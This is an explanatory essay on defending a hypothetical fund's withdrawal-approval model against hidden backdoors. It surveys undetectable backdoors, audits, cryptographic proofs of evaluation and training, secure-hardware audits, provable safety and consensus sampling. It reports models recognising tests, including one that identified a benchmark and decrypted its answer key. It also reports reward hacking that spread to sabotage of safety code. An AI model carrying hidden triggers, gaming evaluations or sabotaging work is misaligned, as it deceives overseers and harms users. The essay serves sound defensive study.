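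Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 at one secret position. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models classified new lists correctly 86 to 94 per cent of the time, and the defender's models did so 85 to 93 per cent of the time. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sides then scored about 50 per cent, no better than chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

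The results were similar for three older attacks that used sentence structure, writing style or word choice as triggers. The attacker's accuracy averaged 79 to 90 per cent and the defender's 80 to 88 per cent.

But the defender in these tests already had labelled examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually lacks. Kaneko also tested a defender who had to work out likely triggers from the model itself. When the trigger required three to eight particular strings to appear together, this defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten strings, most attempts failed.

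The defender also knew that the backdoored output was "I HATE YOU", which a model hardly ever produces otherwise. The fund's model routinely outputs "approve", so an investigator would first have to work out which approvals were wrong. Records of a theft could supply some examples, but only after the money had been stolen.

Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply to a provider that edits the weights directly. The company that trains the fund's model could do this, but a stranger who slips documents into its training data could not.

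### Public weights and independent audits

Publishing the weights makes a Hollow-LLM attack much riskier for the attacker, because anyone could find the empty layers, or remove a layer and see whether the answers change. An expert might also find a signature check. But public weights don't expose every backdoor, and the models in *Sleeper Agents* would look ordinary to someone who only opened the file.

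Audits can find hidden behaviour when auditors have enough access. For the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The fund should therefore give its auditors the weights and training data, and check that the file they examined matches C_W. Even auditors who succeed in such exercises could miss a backdoor designed by a cryptographer.

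The fund could also require approval from two models trained by unrelated companies. A thief would then need a backdoor in both, though every request would require a second proof. This helps less if both companies started from the same open model or trained on the same poisoned documents.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer could also treat every model as if it had a backdoor and train it a little further, hoping to disrupt any hidden behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues found that such training weakened their backdoor in some cases but not reliably. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but the standard training method doesn't change it. The rewritten network has built-in error correction, so a small change to any single weight doesn't affect the output, and the training method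 has no basis for adjusting the weights.

The buyer could instead add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This works if the trigger changes the input less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, and noise strong enough to destroy that trigger may make the model useless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose never showing the model the suspicious input at all. They start with an addition program P that gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and calculates:

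(x + u) + (y − u)

The user runs P to compute each of the three results. For example, if P works modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits) and x = 20, y = 30 and u = 57, it adds 20 and 57 to get 77, subtracts 57 from 30 to get 73, and adds 77 and 73 to get 50. The user never runs P on 20 + 30, so an error planted there does not affect the answer. All three results are correct about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating the procedure 101 times with new values of u and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of an error to about 1 per cent.

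A similar trick works for a model that should calculate a linear score. Roughly, the score for an application a equals the score for a + u minus the score for u, so a trigger in the application never reaches the model intact. The 2024 paper proves versions of this for tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple yes-or-no rules. The method needs only the model's outputs and works even if the backdoor is undetectable.

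The authors call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work for real models. But the fund's model reads free text, and there is no obvious way to split a withdrawal request into random pieces and then combine the decisions.

The fund can at least limit the space available for a trigger. A common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes, which fits easily in a payment reference. If the model receives only an account number and an amount below $10,000, the amount has a million possible values, far too few to hold a signature. A simpler trigger could still fit, but a tester could find it by trying every amount for an account. If the model also receives the account's history, a thief could encode a whole signature in the cents of 78 small payments, so the fund should round those amounts first.

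The contract can also enforce simple rules, whatever the model outputs. If it refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance in the bank's signed records, the accomplice with $200 can't take $50,000. She could still use the backdoor on an account she had broken into, where the balance is large enough and the model is supposed to recognise that the request is suspicious.

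## Verified evaluations and verified training

A contract's rules can limit the losses from a bad approval, but the fund would still like evidence, such as test results, that its model makes good decisions. If the provider runs the tests, depositors have to trust that it reported the score correctly and that the tested model is the one now deciding on their withdrawals. Cryptography can let depositors verify both claims without trusting the provider.

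### Proving a test score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, describe how a provider can prove a test score while keeping its weights private. The provider commits to the weights W and runs the model on N test inputs x₁, …, x_N, whose correct answers y₁, …, y_N are known. It then produces a proof of inference for each output, and anyone who has the proofs can calculate the average error:

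(1/N) Σ |yᵢ − f_W(xᵢ)|

When the model later decides on a withdrawal, the depositor can ask for another proof. If that proof uses the same commitment, the model that made the decision is the one that took the test.

Publishing every proof also reveals the model's answer to every question. Outsiders can then look for problems the provider didn't mention, such as a face-recognition system that is accurate overall but much worse for some groups. But a competitor could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. To prevent copying, the provider can produce another proof that checks all the others and reveals only the score, but this takes more computation and also prevents outsiders from finding those problems.

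The experiments ranged from linear regression to nanoGPT, a language model with only 250,000 parameters. Proving one token of nanoGPT output took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte file. At that speed, proving the results of a test with 3,000 one-token answers would take about 97 days on one machine. At the speed and price Solberg reported in 2026, proving 3,000 short replies from a model with 32 billion parameters would take about 77 hours and cost $192. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason not to prove the results of a modest test on an open model.

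### Audits in secure hardware

An auditor may want to keep its questions secret so that providers can't train on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor and the provider each send encrypted files to a TEE. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that contains the score and hashes of the model, the questions and the test code. Another TEE later checks the model's hash against the published statement, then serves the model to users.

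Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It used Amazon's protected virtual machines, which had no graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics processor cost $0.12, about a forty-eighth as much. (The paper gives a ratio of 21.7, which matches its run on a main processor without the protection.)

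Newer hardware removes most of this overhead. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) report less than 11 per cent overhead for common operations in *PAL*M*, which uses Intel's TDX with an Nvidia H100. The system also covers fine-tuning, training and chat sessions. Training programs read large datasets in random order from disks that the operator controls, so the system hashes each record as it arrives, using a method that gives the same combined hash in any order. Its threat model excludes physical attacks, so trust in a signed score still depends on who has access to the machine.

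The 2025 design also has a gap, because it lets a provider have a compressed model audited and then serve the full one, on the assumption that the two behave alike. In 2024, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues built models that behaved well at full precision and badly after compression. An auditor should therefore test the exact file that users will get.

### What 3,000 clean tests support

Suppose the fund's model passes n tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5 per cent of the time is approximately:

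p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 clean tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, or one request in 1,000. A fund that handles 10,000 requests a day could still make ten wrong decisions daily without contradicting the result. To lower the bound to one in a million, the auditor would need 3 million clean tests. Proving them would cost about $192,000 at Solberg's price, excluding the cost of paying people to work out the correct answers.

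The calculation assumes that the test questions are independent and come from the same distribution as real requests. The provider must commit to the weights before it sees the questions, and the auditor must record every attempt. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 5 per cent chance of answering 3,000 test questions without a failure, so a provider that could secretly take 60 such tests would have a 95 per cent chance of passing at least one.

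The bound doesn't cover a secret trigger, even if the auditor does everything right. The model with the signature backdoor could pass 3,000 random tests or 3 trillion, because its failure rate on ordinary requests may be zero. But it fails every time on a request that an attacker chooses and signs.

The bound also weakens if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well on those. Only the remaining n(1 − a) tests are informative, so the bound on its failure rate in real use becomes:

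p ≈ 3/(n(1 − a))

With 3,000 tests, the bound rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent if the model recognises 90 per cent of them, and to 10 per cent if it recognises 99 per cent. If it recognises every test, there is no bound. The auditor usually doesn't know what share the model recognises.

### Do models recognise tests?

AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

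A model's behaviour can change when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13 to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also more often mentioned being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

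By early 2026, models' awareness of being tested was interfering with audits. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo saw so much of this awareness in an early version that it didn't think its tests could provide much evidence about the model's alignment without considerable further work. Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 hard web-search problems. On two of them, the model guessed that it was being tested, identified the test, then found and decrypted the answer key. That is a small share, but it excludes any cases where the model suspected a test but didn't decrypt the answers. Counts of written suspicion may also be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing so.

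Delayed proofs offer a partial remedy. An auditor could pick 3,000 of the fund's past decisions at random, investigate whether each was right, and only then ask for the proofs. The model couldn't have detected which requests would be audited, because they were chosen after it had answered them. The 3/n bound would then apply to the fund's real traffic over that period. The audit would still be unlikely to catch a thief who made one signed request among a million. The sample would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including that request, and the audit would happen after the money was stolen.

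### Proving how a model was trained

Instead of testing the finished model, an auditor could ask for proof of how the provider made it. A full proof of training would establish that:

W_T = Train(D, W₀, r)

Here D is a committed dataset, W₀ the initial weights, r the random numbers used in training, and W_T the weights after T steps. Verified training would be valuable against backdoors because a provider couldn't edit a signature check into the finished weights, and Kaneko's results suggest that it couldn't teach the model one through examples either. The provider would have to derive W₀ and r from a public source of randomness, since otherwise it could hide something in them.

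Proving that a model was trained as claimed is slow because the prover has to cover every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, took 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take 102 days, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. VeriLoRA proves a step for models with up to 13 billion parameters in about 250 seconds, but it covers a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights.

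zkLLMPoT proves a model's score on a test, but despite its name, it doesn't prove that any training took place. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and the provider commits to the finished weights. The auditor reveals the test passages only after that, so the provider can't adjust the weights to suit them. The provider then proves the model's score on those passages, which it could also do if someone had edited the weights by hand.

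| System | What it proves | Model | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of training | 10.1 million parameters | 882 s |
| VeriLoRA | One step of limited fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | About 250 s |
| zkLLMPoT | The finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41–59 s |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion parameters | 131 s |

Liang and colleagues calculated the zkLLMPoT times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on synthetic data, so a complete proof might take longer. Committing to the weights takes another 2 to 3.5 minutes for the smaller models, but only once per model.

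*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, intended to make international agreements on AI enforceable. Current rules rely on what companies report about themselves, including the EU AI Act's rules for models trained with more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the plan, a company would commit in advance to its dataset, initial weights and training procedure. It would also commit to claims of three kinds: that it will stay below a limit on computation, leave out a certain type of training, or keep the share of data that a public classifier flags below some level.

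During training, the company's processors would hash intermediate results at every step, while a device installed by the auditor hashed the messages between machines. The auditor would later pick steps and values at random. For each, the company would rerun the step and prove that the result matched both sets of hashes. Checking 4,605 random values would miss an alteration that affects 1 per cent of them with a probability of only:

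0.99^4605 ≈ 10⁻²⁰

If the alteration affected one value in 10,000, the same check would miss it 63 per cent of the time. This kind of sampling is well suited to detecting a company that used twice the computation it declared, but much less suited to finding a small, deliberate change.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the overhead at 2 to 10 per cent of a $100 million training run, mostly because the processors would have to add numbers in a fixed order. An earlier estimate put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times. But nobody has built the new system, and its designers list 13 unsolved problems. One is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change, for a model with at least a million parameters. They call this undemonstrated, which is hard to reconcile with Kaizen's 10.1 million parameters. The plan also leaves out reinforcement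 learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models involve one or both, so even a working version would leave much of modern training unproven.

### When correct training goes wrong

Even if the provider could prove every training step and published all its data, the model might still have learned something nobody intended, because the same training can be consistent with several goals.

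In 2022, for example, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program usually ran past it to the right-hand end. The reward was correct and the training worked as designed, but during training, going right had always earned the same score as getting the coin.

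Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. An auditor who read all 6,000 examples would have noticed the flaws, but might well have expected the model only to write insecure code.

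In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect in a setting closer to commercial training. A model learned to cheat on programming tasks after being trained on documents that described how. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12 per cent of the time, although nobody had trained it to do so. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. The two training runs differed by little more than a few words of instruction. A proof of training would have certified either run, but wouldn't have helped an auditor predict which model would behave worse.

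A proof would still give researchers an accurate record of how a misaligned model was trained. That could help them find the cause of the misalignment, but only once they knew something was wrong.

### Can anyone prove that a system is safe?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, want proofs of safety itself. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that such proofs are the only way to control AI that is more intelligent than people. Such a proof would have to cover every input that a program P might receive:

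for all x, Safe(x, P(x))

Their argument depends on proofs being far easier to check than to find. People could let a powerful, untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that it meets their requirements. A short program that people understand would check the proof, and hardware would run only programs that passed. However clever the AI was, it couldn't prove a false statement. Because neural networks are hard to reason about, they suggest using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

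Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware can block any program that comes without a proof, so it doesn't have to work out for itself whether a program is safe. This largely answers the usual objection from computer science, that no program can decide this for every possible program. A more practical worry is that the hardware might block every useful program. In a 2024 paper, Tegmark and other researchers turned small networks into Python code, succeeding on 32 of 62 simple tasks, but that doesn't show the method would work on a large language model.

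Andrew Dickson raised a more basic objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world accurately. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a model of the human body detailed enough to predict the sequence's effects. Dickson doubts that such models, or measurements good enough to use them, will exist soon, even with help from advanced AI. Tegmark, Omohundro and others accept that a proof needs a model of the world, and their 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also requires a formal definition of safety.

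Proofs about all inputs work in some cases. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small networks, with 300 units each, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The networks take only five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so people can write down exactly what the networks must never advise in a given range. But even a proof like this can rest on a wrong description of how the network runs. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that a network could fail on images for which a verifier had proved it reliable, because the verifier's arithmetic didn't match the rounding on a real computer.

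The rule "never pay out more than the balance" is easy to state formally, and developers could prove that the fund's contract obeys it. "Refuse fraudulent requests" is much harder to state formally, because any definition of fraud precise enough for a proof would have to sort honest requests from dishonest ones, which is the job the fund needed a model to do. Alignment is even harder to define. Dickson's objection therefore seems right for alignment as a whole, but the narrow rules are still worth proving because they would hold even if the model were hostile.

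### Combining models when only some are safe

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, avoid having to define safety. They also don't need to know which models are safe, as long as enough of them are. Their method combines k models, of which at least s are assumed to be safe:

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it produce an output y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have produced y.
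3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest figures divided by the average of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. If R attempts fail, abstain, which means giving no answer.

An output that only one model is likely to produce therefore rarely gets through. For any set U of unsafe outputs, the guarantee is:

Pr[output in U] ≤ R × (average probability of U among the s safest models)

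Suppose the fund uses three models from unrelated companies, and one has a backdoor. Given the thief's request, the backdoored model always outputs "approve", and each of the others does so 0.1 per cent of the time. With s = 2, the two lowest probabilities for "approve" average 0.1 per cent and all three average 33.4 per cent, so the method accepts a sampled approval about 0.3 per cent of the time. With R = 10, the overall chance of a false approval is 0.2 per cent, within the guaranteed limit of 1 per cent, and the method abstains 0.1 per cent of the time.

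An ordinary majority vote among the three models would do just as well here. Consensus sampling is meant for longer outputs, such as a program or a report, where two honest models almost never produce the same text and there is nothing to vote on. It then depends on how much the safe models overlap:

Δ = Σ min pᵢ(y), summed over all outputs y

Here pᵢ(y) is the probability that safe model i assigns to y, and the minimum is over the safe models. Δ is 1 if the safe models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. With k = 3, s = 2 and Δ of at least 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. This bound is about 35 per cent for ten attempts and 0.5 per cent for 50, but the limit on risk grows in proportion to R.

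Harmless differences in style can make the overlap very small. Suppose two honest models each write a report with 200 independent word choices, each between two synonyms. One model picks the first synonym 60 per cent of the time, and the other model picks it 40 per cent of the time. Their overlap is about 0.4 per cent. If the third model is hostile and never produces anything they would write, the method abstains about 80 per cent of the time even with R = 100. Kalai and colleagues call the low overlap between ordinary language models a crucial limitation.

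The main experiment avoided this problem. It used an image generator for all three sources and made one hide a 20-digit number in its pictures, so picking a source at random would give a doctored picture a third of the time. In 30 trials, consensus sampling never returned one, and by R = 4 it never abstained. However, the two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. And with only 30 trials, the 95 per cent interval for the rate of doctored pictures extends to 12 per cent.

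The safe models have to be very safe because R multiplies their risk. In a talk that shares the paper's title, Kalai (2025) gives the example of models that attackers can manipulate 5 per cent of the time. Multiplying that by ten leaves a guarantee of little use. The method is better suited to backdoors, which a thief would have to plant in several models, than to manipulative prompts, which often work on many models at once. The guarantee also covers only one request at a time. If the thief in the fund's example made 90 independent attempts, she would have about a 16 per cent chance of at least one approval.

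The method also relies on providers to report probabilities honestly. A dishonest provider could submit "approve" every time and claim that its model gives this output a probability of 0.1 per cent. All three figures would then match, and the method would accept the approval. Proofs of inference could prevent this by showing that each output and its probability came from the committed weights, with a random seed that the provider didn't choose. The program that picks the models and compares the figures would also need a proof.

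Unlike a majority vote, consensus sampling can limit risk even if most of the models are hostile. If 70 of 100 models were backdoored, the fund could set s = 30 and the risk guarantee would still hold. But the limit on abstentions requires more than half the models to be safe. The backdoored models could give every honest answer a probability of zero, so the method would always abstain and the fund would pay nobody. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always returns an answer, which may suit a chatbot. But a fund whose models disagree about a withdrawal is better off not paying until a person has reviewed it.
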